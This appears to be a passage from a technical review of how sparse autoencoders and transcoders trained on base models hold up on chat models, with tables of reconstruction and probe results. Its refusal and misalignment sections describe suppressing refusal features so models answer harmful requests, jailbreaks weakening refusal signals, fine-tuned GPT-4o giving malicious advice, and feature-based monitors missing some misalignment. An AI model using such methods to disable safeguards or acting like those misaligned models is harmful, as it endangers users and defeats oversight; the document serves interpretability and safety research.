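Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses the features it already has, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. In symbols, a chat model's activation would be roughly

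x_chat = Σᵢ (aᵢ + Δaᵢ) dᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ nⱼ

where the dᵢ are the base model's directions, aᵢ their old strengths and the nⱼ new directions. A base SAE can cope with the changes Δaᵢ, because its encoder measures the strengths afresh for each activation. It has no features for the nⱼ, so these lower explained variance. If later layers barely use them to predict the next token, the loss hardly changes.

Small rotations of the old directions would also lower explained variance noticeably while changing the predictions little, even if chat training added no new features. For example, if chat training turns a feature's direction by 20 degrees, a base SAE that can only write the old direction misses sin²(20°), or 12%, of the feature's squared length. If later layers have changed to match the new direction, they still receive cos(20°), or 94%, of the feature's strength.

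If chat training only added features and changed the strengths of existing ones, an SAE trained on the chat model should also work well on the base model, because the chat model would still have all the base model's features. This nearly holds in Qwen, where the chat SAE explains 69.9% of the variance in the base model and the base SAE explains 74.4%. It holds less well in Mistral, where the figures are 52.6% and 68.1%, a larger drop than when the base SAE is used on the chat model. Mistral's chat training may therefore have altered or weakened some of the base model's features so much that the chat SAE didn't learn them.

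Researchers could look for new directions by applying SAE Boost, which Koriagin and colleagues used for Russian, to the base SAE's errors in the chat model. If a few hundred added features recovered most of the missing variance and fired mainly in conversations, that would support the new-directions hypothesis. If they improved reconstruction just as much on web pages, rotation would be more likely.

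New features may matter for behaviour even if they have little effect on average loss. The first few words of a reply often determine what kind of reply it will be, and after that the model can infer how to continue from the text so far. An average over all tokens could hide a large error in those first words, as it could in the answers to mathematics exercises. Measuring KL(p‖q) at each position in the reply would reveal the error, as would letting the spliced model write its own replies.

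### Template tokens

Every conversation also contains template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. They are few, so they hardly affect averages over all tokens, and researchers sometimes exclude them. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs without the tokens that open the user's turn, because these tokens have unusually large activations and are identical in every document. The SAEs were therefore not trained to reconstruct the activations on those tokens.

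The training data included the tokens that open the model's turn, but the evaluation averages explained variance over these tokens and the user's message together. If a message has 100 tokens and the opening of the reply has five, the opening makes up less than 5% of the positions, so the SAE could reconstruct it badly without much effect on the score.

This gap matters because, by those tokens, the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate its first word. Researchers studying refusal often take measurements there. Qian and Scherrer also found that some SAEs did poorly at the last token before the answer in translation prompts, which suggests that SAEs should be scored separately at such positions.

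Explained variance needs a small change to be useful at a single template position. The token is always the same, so a large part of its activation is the same in every conversation. An SAE could reproduce that constant part, miss everything that depends on the request, and still get a high score relative to the mean of ordinary text. Writing x̄ₜ for the mean activation at template position t, a stricter score is

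1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄ₜ‖²

with both averages taken over conversations at that position. An SAE that reproduces only the constant part scores 0.

### Does depth matter?

Most of these experiments used middle layers, and the deepest SAEs in the Gemma 2 comparison were about three quarters of the way through the model. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, including some much closer to the output. Dream is a diffusion language model, which fills in a row of masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on the base and instruction-tuned versions, then inserted each set of SAEs into the tuned model.

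The base SAE changed the loss about as much as the tuned model's SAE at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but increased it clearly more at layer 27, the deepest tested. The pattern was the same on replies of 30 tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's activations at layer 27 lack directions that the tuned model needs to follow instructions.

Some decline with depth is to be expected, because the effects of changed weights add up in the residual stream:

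x_chat − x_base = Δ(token vector) + Σ Δ(attention output) + Σ Δ(MLP output)

where each Δ is the difference between the chat and base models and the sums run over all earlier layers. But this would suggest a gradual decline, and the SAEs matched closely as late as layer 23. The sudden gap at layer 27 points to a change specific to the end of the network. Measuring the similarity of base and tuned activations at every layer from 23 to 27 would show where it starts.

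Agreement at the early layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because splicing an SAE into the first layers of Dream can lower the loss. Two SAEs with similar loss scores may therefore still be inaccurate. In the base version of Dream, the two SAEs had similar effects on the loss at layer 1 but differed in explained variance. It is also unclear whether agreement breaks down near the output in ordinary chat models, since Dream is a diffusion model and trains on a different task. The result is a good reason to test an SAE at the layer where it will be used, especially if that is one of the last layers.

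### What newer suites provide for chat models

The developers of the newer suites have drawn different conclusions from the evidence on transfer. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune their base SAEs for Gemma 3 on the chat models' replies. They took the prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between users and various chat models. This training adapts the SAEs to both the chat models' weights and chat text, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists a chat version of every base SAE among the main improvements over the first suite.

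Starting from the base SAE also makes the two dictionaries easier to compare, because feature 500 in the chat SAE began as feature 500 in the base SAE. But its meaning may have changed during training, so before treating the two features as the same, a researcher should check that they still fire on the same text and point in similar directions.

*Qwen-Scope* trains its SAEs on the base version of six of its seven models and on the instruction-tuned version of the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. All the SAEs were trained on pretraining data. Anyone who uses them to study the chat version of Qwen3-8B is therefore relying on them to transfer from the base model. The Qwen Team also filtered outliers out of training. These are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token, so the SAEs may be inaccurate on them even in the base models.

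How much this matters depends on how the SAE is used. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of a model that answers an English prompt partly in Chinese. It identifies a strongly active feature for Chinese and suppresses it by adding a negative multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. The rest of the activation is unchanged, so the SAE's reconstruction error never enters the model. For this method to transfer from the base model to the chat model, the feature only has to keep firing on Chinese and its direction has to keep the same effect. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction is much more demanding, because the reconstruction error then enters the model.

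He and colleagues chose the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 because these are closer to the models that people use. They trained their SAEs on these models, but with text from educational web pages. The chat SAEs for Mistral were similarly trained on the Pile, and they lost 15 percentage points of explained variance on the model's replies. It would be worth checking whether the Qwen3 SAEs show a similar drop before using them on conversations.

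### Longer conversations, reasoning and agents

A single instruction followed by a short reply is the easiest conversation to test. Lieberum and colleagues list conversations with several turns as future work. Chat models now also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents call tools and read the results. Good scores on short replies may not carry over to these uses.

Sequence length is one possible problem. The GPT-4o SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the SAEs for Dream on sequences of 2,048. A chain of reasoning can be much longer. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error levels off within the first 1,024 tokens, but that was measured on pretraining text. The error could rise again when an activation has to carry intermediate results from several thousand tokens earlier.

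In agent transcripts, the model writes the plans and tool calls but not the tool results, which may be program output, error messages or web pages. Added loss on those results therefore has the same weakness as a measure that it has on user messages. The training data for Gemma 3's chat SAEs was built from prompts in ordinary conversations with chat models, so it probably contains few tool results.

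An evaluation of such transcripts should therefore score the model's own text, the users' messages, the tool results and the template tokens separately, with and without outliers. For the model's own text, KL(p‖q) at each position would show whether errors grow over a long transcript or concentrate where the model makes a decision, such as which tool to use next. For the other three, explained variance and the effect on the model's next message are more informative than the loss on the text itself.

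## Refusal, misaligned personas and classifiers: tests on specific behaviours

Researchers often use an SAE to study a single behaviour, such as a chat model's refusal to answer a harmful request. In tests on refusal, SAEs trained on conversations were better than SAEs trained on web text at preserving the signal that controls it, even where average scores were close. Researchers have still used web-text SAEs to find features that change a model's behaviour, including one that makes GPT-4o give malicious answers. But when the prompts changed, classifiers built on SAE features mostly did worse than those built on the raw activations.

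### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that editing one direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. The usual estimate of this refusal direction is

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

To test an SAE, researchers can repeat the calculation with its reconstructions and compare the result, r̂, with r. Each reconstruction is the activation minus an error e, so

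r̂ = r − (mean e on harmful requests − mean e on harmless requests)

Errors that are the same on every request cancel out, and random errors mostly average out. This leaves the error that differs systematically between harmful and harmless requests. An SAE therefore can't do well on this test just by reproducing the constant part of a template token's activation.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the original and reconstructed refusal directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used Gemma Scope's SAEs, which come from the base model, and versions that they had fine-tuned on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of a million conversations. The cosine similarity between r and r̂ was 0.86 with the base SAEs and 0.98 with the fine-tuned ones. The share of r̂'s squared length that lies off the refusal direction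 is one minus the square of the cosine:

base SAEs: 1 − 0.86² = 0.26

fine-tuned SAEs: 1 − 0.98² = 0.04

The corresponding angles are about 31 and 11 degrees. Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's would have a cosine similarity close to zero, so the base SAEs preserve most of the direction, but about a quarter of what they reconstruct lies outside it. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not reveal an SAE that made the refusal signal too weak.

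The fine-tuning covered layers 12 to 16, and the researchers measured the loss at each layer on three kinds of text. The table gives the range of added loss across the five layers, calculated from their figures.

| Text | Clean loss | Loss added by base SAEs | Loss added by fine-tuned SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, without chat tokens | 2.859 | 0.128 to 0.314 | 0.075 to 0.329 |
| Harmful requests, with chat tokens | 5.646 | −0.281 to −0.011 | −0.021 to 0.146 |
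| The model's replies to Alpaca instructions | 0.299 | 0.125 to 0.179 | 0.022 to 0.036 |

Yeo and colleagues describe the losses of the base and fine-tuned SAEs as similar. Loss recovered on the replies is 98–99% for the base SAEs and a rounded 100% for the fine-tuned ones, but in nats the base SAEs add four to seven times as much loss on the replies. On the harmful requests, the base SAEs appear slightly better than the fine-tuned ones and even improve on the untouched model. Judged by loss on these requests alone, the base SAEs would be the better choice, although they preserve refusal less accurately. This is the familiar problem with loss on users' messages, which chat models predict badly.

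The researchers considered the larger loss on replies unimportant for their method, because they select features from the prompts, where both sets of SAEs had comparable losses. This reasoning doesn't apply to the gap in cosine similarity, which they describe as slight. But their method doesn't depend on r̂, because it compares individual features with the refusal direction computed from the model's own activations. The gap matters more for explaining the refusal direction as a sum of features, since the features then have to add up to the right vector.

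### Web text or conversations?

The fine-tuned SAEs had been trained on both the chat model's activations and conversations, so either could explain the improvement from 0.86 to 0.98. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had separated the two in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up to their experiments on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. They trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers also formatted the Pile documents as user messages in Qwen's chat template, so that both SAEs would be trained on the template tokens.

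| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss added (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on, but neither fails on the other kind. A researcher might reasonably decide from these scores that the Pile SAE was good enough for conversations.

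The difference was much larger when Kissane and colleagues examined the refusal direction, which they calculated from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the prompt. An SAE's decoder is linear, so the rebuilt direction is a weighted sum of the feature directions dᵢ:

r̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the feature's average activation on the harmful instructions minus its average on the harmless ones. The researchers took the k features with the largest weights, refitted the weights to match the true direction as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reach a lower error than a single feature from the conversation SAE. The full reconstruction from the conversation SAE had a significantly higher cosine similarity to the true direction.

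The features with the largest weights also differed. In the conversation SAE, the top two fired on the template tokens after a harmful request, and the third fired on the same tokens after a harmless one. In the Pile SAE, the top feature often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which fired after harmless instructions, was obviously related to the task.

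Kissane and colleagues then chose the feature from each SAE whose direction was closest to the refusal direction, and removed that feature's direction from all of the model's activations. They tested the model on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the conversation SAE's feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile SAE's feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile feature seemed to represent harm in general, because it often fired on words such as "bomb" rather than at the end of the request.

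The researchers explain this by how often each concept occurs. Web pages often mention harmful things but seldom contain an instruction to help with one. Both SAEs had trained on the template tokens, so those tokens can't be the explanation. In the Pile SAE's training data, however, a web document nearly always came before them, so a feature for how the model reacts to a harmful request would have been of little use in training.

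To compare the effects of text and weights, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on base Qwen, one on each dataset. The base-model SAE trained on conversations rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction more accurately than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model for this purpose. A chat-model SAE trained only on the instructions, without the replies, also beat the Pile SAE, even though this left only 100 million tokens.

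These results are preliminary because they come from one very small chat model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text, and the researchers didn't vary the random seed or the sparsity. But they also found that the refusal direction was spread over many features in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so the problem is probably not limited to Qwen.

### Finding refusal features with base-model SAEs

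A base-model SAE can still contain features that control refusal. Yeo and colleagues used the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs for their main experiments on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has three steps:

1. At each layer, take the ten features whose directions are closest to the refusal direction.
2. Estimate how much each of these contributes to the first word of a refusal, usually "I", and keep the 20 that contribute most.
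3. Multiply the activations of those 20 features by a negative number (−3 for Gemma and −1 for Llama) and check whether the model now gives harmful answers.

The interventions led both models to answer harmful requests. Selecting features only by their effect on the first word worked much worse, and in Gemma it often picked irrelevant features, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax.

The researchers then separated features that mattered for all seven kinds of harm they studied from those that mattered for only some. They interpret the shared features as representing refusal and the others as representing particular harms. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This supports the idea that the model first detects a harmful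 subject, which then activates refusal.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, seem to interrupt that sequence. Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, had GPT-4o rewrite them in plainly harmful terms, and kept those that the models then refused. The refusal features were less active on the disguised versions than on the plain ones, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. For disguised requests that the models had refused, the reductions were only 18% and 10%.

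A search for "refusal" in the automatic labels would have missed these features. One of the Llama features has a label about safety and suitability in usage contexts, and fires in web text on phrases such as an instruction to proceed with extreme caution. The researchers think such features represent caution or a need for approval, which would make sense as parts of refusal.

The success of these interventions is consistent with the poor reconstruction of the refusal direction. Splicing in a single base SAE raised Gemma's loss on its replies from 0.299 to at least 0.424 nats, but suppressing the 20 features raised it only from 0.291 to 0.310. The intervention must therefore have left most of what the SAE fails to reconstruct in the model's activations.

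Yeo and colleagues selected features for each harmful request and tested them on the same request. Their result shows that the dictionary contains features that can be used to stop a refusal, but not that features chosen for one request work on others. A small test in the *LessWrong* post *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more* suggests that refusal features may not work across languages. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, greater activity of one feature went with more refusals in English but fewer in Japanese. The English correlation had a p-value of 0.014, which would be weak evidence if the author found the feature by searching through many.

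### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, provides the best evidence that an SAE trained without conversations can help explain a chat model's behaviour. It examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. GPT-4o trained on 6,000 answers containing insecure code gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on incorrect advice about health or car maintenance has the same effect. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

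The SAE from base GPT-4o has 2.1 million features and was trained on pretraining documents. The researchers applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful training, as follows:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and calculate how much each feature's average activation has increased.
2. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases and add a multiple of each one's direction to the original model's activations.
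3. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers are incoherent.
4. Subtract these directions in the misaligned models and check whether the misalignment decreases.

The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad answers. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

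The two interventions together are much better evidence than a correlation, because the first shows that the direction can produce the behaviour in a model that didn't have it, and the second shows that changing the direction affects the behaviour in models that acquired it through training. In the main experiments, the toxic persona feature's average activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment didn't appear in the tests until the share was between 25% and 75%.

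Three differences may explain why web text worked here but worked badly for refusal. Villains and sarcastic advice are common in web text, so an SAE trained on it is likely to learn features for them, whereas the end of a harmful request to a chat assistant is rare there. OpenAI's SAE was also far larger than the one for Qwen, with 64 times as many features and 340 times as many training tokens, which makes room for rarer concepts. Finally, steering requires less accuracy from an SAE than splicing in its reconstruction does.

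The task was also fairly easy, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew about the behaviour, had prompts that produced it and could detect it with another language model. The extra training was brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably among the largest changes in the activations. The researchers expect that studying the effects of more extensive training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn features from two models at once. The study doesn't compare the SAE with one trained on conversations, so it can't show whether such an SAE would have revealed further features.

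### Classifiers on shifted prompts

Another way to test SAE features is to use them as inputs to a classifier, or probe, that detects some property of a text. A probe on the raw activation can use any of its thousands of dimensions, including ones that happen to correlate with the answer in the training data. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to rely on chance correlations and so work better on unfamiliar text.

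In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with a logistic regression on the raw activation at layer 20. Both probes used only the last token of the text.

Eight of their tasks changed the prompts between training and testing. Three changed the language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with those of cartoon characters, and two used existing, harder versions of grammar and logical inference tests. Each shifted test set had 300 examples. The SAE probes often generalised worse than the probes on raw activations, and did worse overall.

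One task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The researchers trained the probes on English sentences and tested them on French translations. One SAE feature that fired on living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all, so it represented the English phrase rather than the concept.

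Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features. They took three tasks on which the SAE probes generalised badly, had a language model rank the top eight features by relevance, and removed the least relevant. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC on the shifted prompts by 0.024 and 0.052. This was much less than the probes had lost when the prompts changed, so most of the loss came from the relevant features.

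The raw activations may work better for at least two reasons. The SAE may discard the information that carries over to new prompts, or it may keep that information but spread it over many features that the probe doesn't use. A probe on the SAE's full reconstruction would help distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as a probe on the raw activations, the problem would be the selection of features.

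SAE probes did no better when the prompts stayed the same. Across 113 datasets, adding them to the methods available for selection on validation data slightly reduced average performance. They gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels. SAE probes that used every token beat last-token probes on raw activations in 19.6% of the datasets tested, but in only 8.7% when the raw-activation probes also used every token.

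SAEs with better fidelity scores also haven't produced clearly better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

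*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with Gemma 2 SAEs on a different task, recognising whether a question can be answered. Probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features when the training and test questions came from the same domain. On other domains, the SAE features gave inconsistent results.

### Detecting harmful intent

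In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with a direct safety use. The prompts included various jailbreaks, and the team used new jailbreaks to test how well the probes generalised. The SAE probes performed worse than linear probes on the raw activations, which were almost perfect and took little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

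Yeo and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They trained probes to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on plainly harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had answered. Probes on the refusal features averaged 0.86 for Gemma and 0.75 for Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for probes on raw activations.

But the two studies measure different things. Yeo and colleagues count "harmless" as the correct answer for the disguised requests, because the model didn't refuse them. The next table shows their scores converted into the share of harmful requests that each probe classified as harmful.

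| Probe | Gemma: plain requests | Gemma: disguised requests | Llama: plain requests | Llama: disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 85% | 48% | 97% | 97% |
| Refusal features | 88% | 15% | 83% | 34% |

The refusal features are better at predicting whether the model will refuse, but the raw activations are much better at detecting disguised harm, which agrees with Google DeepMind's result. In Llama, the probe on raw activations recognised 97% of the disguised requests as harmful even though the model had answered them. A filter meant to catch requests that the model wrongly answers should therefore use the raw activations. Google DeepMind's probes may have detected harm more reliably than the one on Gemma because their training prompts included some jailbreaks.

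### How much of a behaviour the features explain

The experiments on refusal and misalignment identify features that influence a behaviour. They don't show that these features account for all of it, partly because the interventions are stronger than simply removing a feature. Suppose that refusal depends on the sum of many contributions, and the selected features supply 40% of the total. Setting them to zero leaves 60% of the signal, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Multiplying them by −3, as Yeo and colleagues did in Gemma, gives

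0.6 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

The signal has changed sign and the model complies, even though the intervention didn't change the features that supplied most of the signal. Subtracting a large multiple of the toxic persona direction can likewise outweigh causes of misalignment that the SAE didn't find. Setting the features to zero would give a better idea of how much they contribute.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes evidence that its features don't fully account for misaligned behaviour. The researchers divided this behaviour into categories and found that each set of harmful training data produced a different mix. No single feature reproduced any trained model's mix. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features increased errors. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on ordinary answers written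 by people, it sometimes gave rambling, misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. They believe this is a different phenomenon. If so, a monitor based on that feature could miss it.

Steering also can't show which representation the model normally uses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, but steering along any of them has much the same effect. The model refuses more requests, including harmless ones. A feature can therefore work well for steering even if it doesn't match the direction the model uses for the kind of refusal under study.

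A researcher could test whether the SAE missed part of the refusal signal by keeping its features on a harmful request but replacing its reconstruction error with the error from a harmless one. If the model refused less often, the error must have contained part of the signal. Repeating the test with the error from a different harmful request would show how much of the change came just from disturbing the activation. Features can fall well short in such comparisons, as they did on Qian and Scherrer's translation prompts.

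## Transcoders under changes of text and model

Most of the experiments so far tested SAEs. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation, so it can also fail because further training has changed the layer, or because the transcoder computes the right output in a different way from the layer. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, replacing one layer with a transcoder added little loss, even on unfamiliar English text. But even a perfect copy of a base model's layers would be a poor substitute for the layers of a reasoning model made from it. When transcoders replace every layer, their errors can build up. Two recent evaluations of such replacements give only averages over mixed text.

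### A geometric account of the damage

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain why a dictionary might fail on new text. They argue that new text changes which directions carry most of the activations' energy (their average squared length), while the dictionary still favours the old directions. For a given kind of text, let

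M = E[h hᵀ]

where h is the activation to be reconstructed, which for a transcoder is the MLP's output. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the energy along one of them. The r directions with the most energy span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Let Π_old and Π_new be the projections onto the active subspaces of the training text and the new text. Π_dec is the projection onto the r directions in which the dictionary's decoder weights are largest, i.e. the top left singular vectors of W_dec. The "faithfulness gap" is then

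Δ(Π_dec) = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

One bound limits how far the active subspace can move:

Δ(Π_old) ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖_F

Here γ_old is the drop in energy from direction r to direction r + 1 on the training text. A small change in M can move the subspace only slightly if this drop is large, but it can swap the two directions if they carry almost the same energy, so in that case the bound allows a large gap. The bound applies to the dictionary only to the extent that Π_dec is close to Π_old.

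Another bound relates the gap to the energy that a projection loses. Let L(Π) = E‖h − Πh‖² on the new text. Then

(γ_new/2) Δ(Π_dec)² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ(Π_dec)²

where γ_new is the same drop in energy on the new text, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues there. The middle term is the avoidable loss, because no other r directions lose less than the active subspace. For example, suppose that activations have only two dimensions, with energies of 4 and 1, and that r = 1. A dictionary direction 30 degrees away from the stronger one gives Δ² = 2 sin²(30°) = 0.5. Both bounds then equal (3/2) × 0.5 = 0.75, so the dictionary loses 0.75 more than it needs to, out of a total energy of 5.

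With hundreds of dimensions, the two bounds can be very far apart. A few outlier activations can make λ₁ very large, and the upper bound is then uninformative about ordinary tokens.

The bounds also describe a projection onto r directions, but a real dictionary can use many more. A transcoder for GPT-2 with about 25,000 features in 768 dimensions can probably write in every direction. A large gap therefore shows only that most of the dictionary's weight lies in other directions, and the dictionary may still cover the new ones. Its reconstruction also depends on which features the encoder activates. Lim and colleagues' bound on the loss includes a separate error term for this, which can be large even when the gap is zero.

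### Newer web pages, financial filings and hallucination prompts

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and TopK SAEs on one layer of each of two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, using OpenWebText for GPT-2 and the Pile for Pythia. They then tested the transcoders and SAEs on web pages collected after each model's pretraining data, on companies' financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to make models hallucinate.

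They scored the last token of 1,000 prompts of each kind. One score is the absolute value of the loss added. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the transcoder's effect depends on its most important features:

comprehensiveness = (ℓ_all − ℓ_rest) / |ℓ_all − ℓ_none|

The three terms are the logit of the target token with all the transcoder's features in place, with the top 32 removed, and with all of them removed. A score of 1 means that removing the top 32 features lowers the logit as much as removing every feature. A score of 1.5 means that removing the top 32 lowers it 1.5 times as much, so the remaining features must, on balance, lower the target token's logit.

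Lim and colleagues take higher scores to mean a more faithful transcoder. However, the score measures only how concentrated the transcoder's effect is, with no comparison to the original layer, because all three logits come from the transcoder's own reconstruction. A transcoder could therefore score well even if the real MLP's effect were more spread out.

The next table gives the results for the unadapted transcoders. The gaps use r = 64, so the largest possible value is 11.31.

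| Model | Text | Gap | Loss added (absolute value) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Held-out training corpus | 5.89 | – | 1.011 |
| GPT-2 | Newer web pages | 6.17 | 0.0281 | 1.017 |
| GPT-2 | Financial filings | 9.79 | 0.0201 | 1.025 |
| GPT-2 | Hallucination prompts | 9.97 | 0.0473 | 0.737 |
| Pythia | Held-out training corpus | 7.73 | – | 0.746 |
| Pythia | Newer web pages | 8.72 | 0.0278 | 1.091 |
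| Pythia | Financial filings | 10.75 | 0.0300 | 0.828 |
| Pythia | Hallucination prompts | 10.46 | 0.0354 | 1.021 |

The added losses are all small. The largest, 0.0473 nats, lowers the typical probability of the correct token to 95% of its previous value. All the text is in English, and a single MLP contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so these results don't conflict with the severe failure of a residual-stream SAE on Russian.

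The comparison with the training corpus, given in an appendix, weakens the claim that new text makes these dictionaries less faithful. Comprehensiveness fell below its value on the training corpus in only one of the six cases, GPT-2 on the hallucination prompts. Pythia's transcoder scored lowest on held-out text from its own training corpus. The Pythia SAE added 0.0246 nats on such text, more than on the newer web pages (0.0216) or the filings (0.0170) and about as much as on the hallucination prompts (0.0252). The prompts themselves also affect these scores, so a higher score on the filings doesn't show that the dictionary suits filings better, but the absence of a drop in most cases leaves little loss of faithfulness to explain.

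The size of the gap also predicts the scores poorly. GPT-2's gap is much larger on the filings than on the newer web pages, yet the transcoder adds less loss on the filings, and its comprehensiveness is almost the same on both. Lim and colleagues found that the gap and the reconstruction error rose together in a small artificial network, but they produced the shift by rotating and rescaling the inputs, the kind of change the theory describes.

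The starting assumption is doubtful for SAEs, because their main directions were far from the training text's active subspace even before the text changed. The share of that active subspace that a dictionary's subspace covers is 1 − Δ²/(2r). On the training corpus, this share is 73% for the GPT-2 transcoder and 53% for the Pythia transcoder, but only 26% and 23% for the corresponding SAEs. A random subspace would cover about 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Pythia.

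### Realigning the dictionary

The repair that Lim and colleagues propose changes only the decoder, so the same features still fire at the same strengths. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on about 2,000 prompts of the new text and find the r directions with the most energy.
2. Keep only the part of each feature's direction that lies in the dictionary's own top r directions, and rotate it into the new active subspace. Of all such rotations, choose the one that changes the dictionary least.
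3. Refit the decoder to 2,048 activations from the new text.

The refit minimises

mean ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ_geom ‖(I − Π_new)W‖_F² + λ_pres ‖W − W̃‖_F²

where z is the list of feature activations and W̃ is the rotated dictionary. The penalties keep the new decoder W close to W̃ and mostly within the active subspace. The solution has an exact formula, so the method needs no training. It takes half a second for GPT-2 and about three seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings.

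Lim and colleagues tested the rotation and the refit separately for the GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts. The gaps in this table use r = 32, so they can be at most 8.

| Version | Gap | Loss added (absolute value) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.0473 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | – | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.0058 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.0014 | 0.96 |

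Closing the gap completely made comprehensiveness much worse. One reason is that the gap depends only on the subspace as a whole, not on each feature's direction within it. If two features swapped directions, the gap would stay the same, but each would write the other's output. The rotated transcoder can also write in only 32 of the 768 dimensions. The refit corrects the directions of individual features by comparing them with real activations.

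The refit alone achieves 90% of the total reduction in loss and about half of the improvement in comprehensiveness, so most of the benefit for the model's predictions comes from fitting the old features to new data. The rotation gives the refit a better starting point. The size of the gap is not a reliable measure of success, because the refit alone achieves these improvements while leaving most of the gap open.

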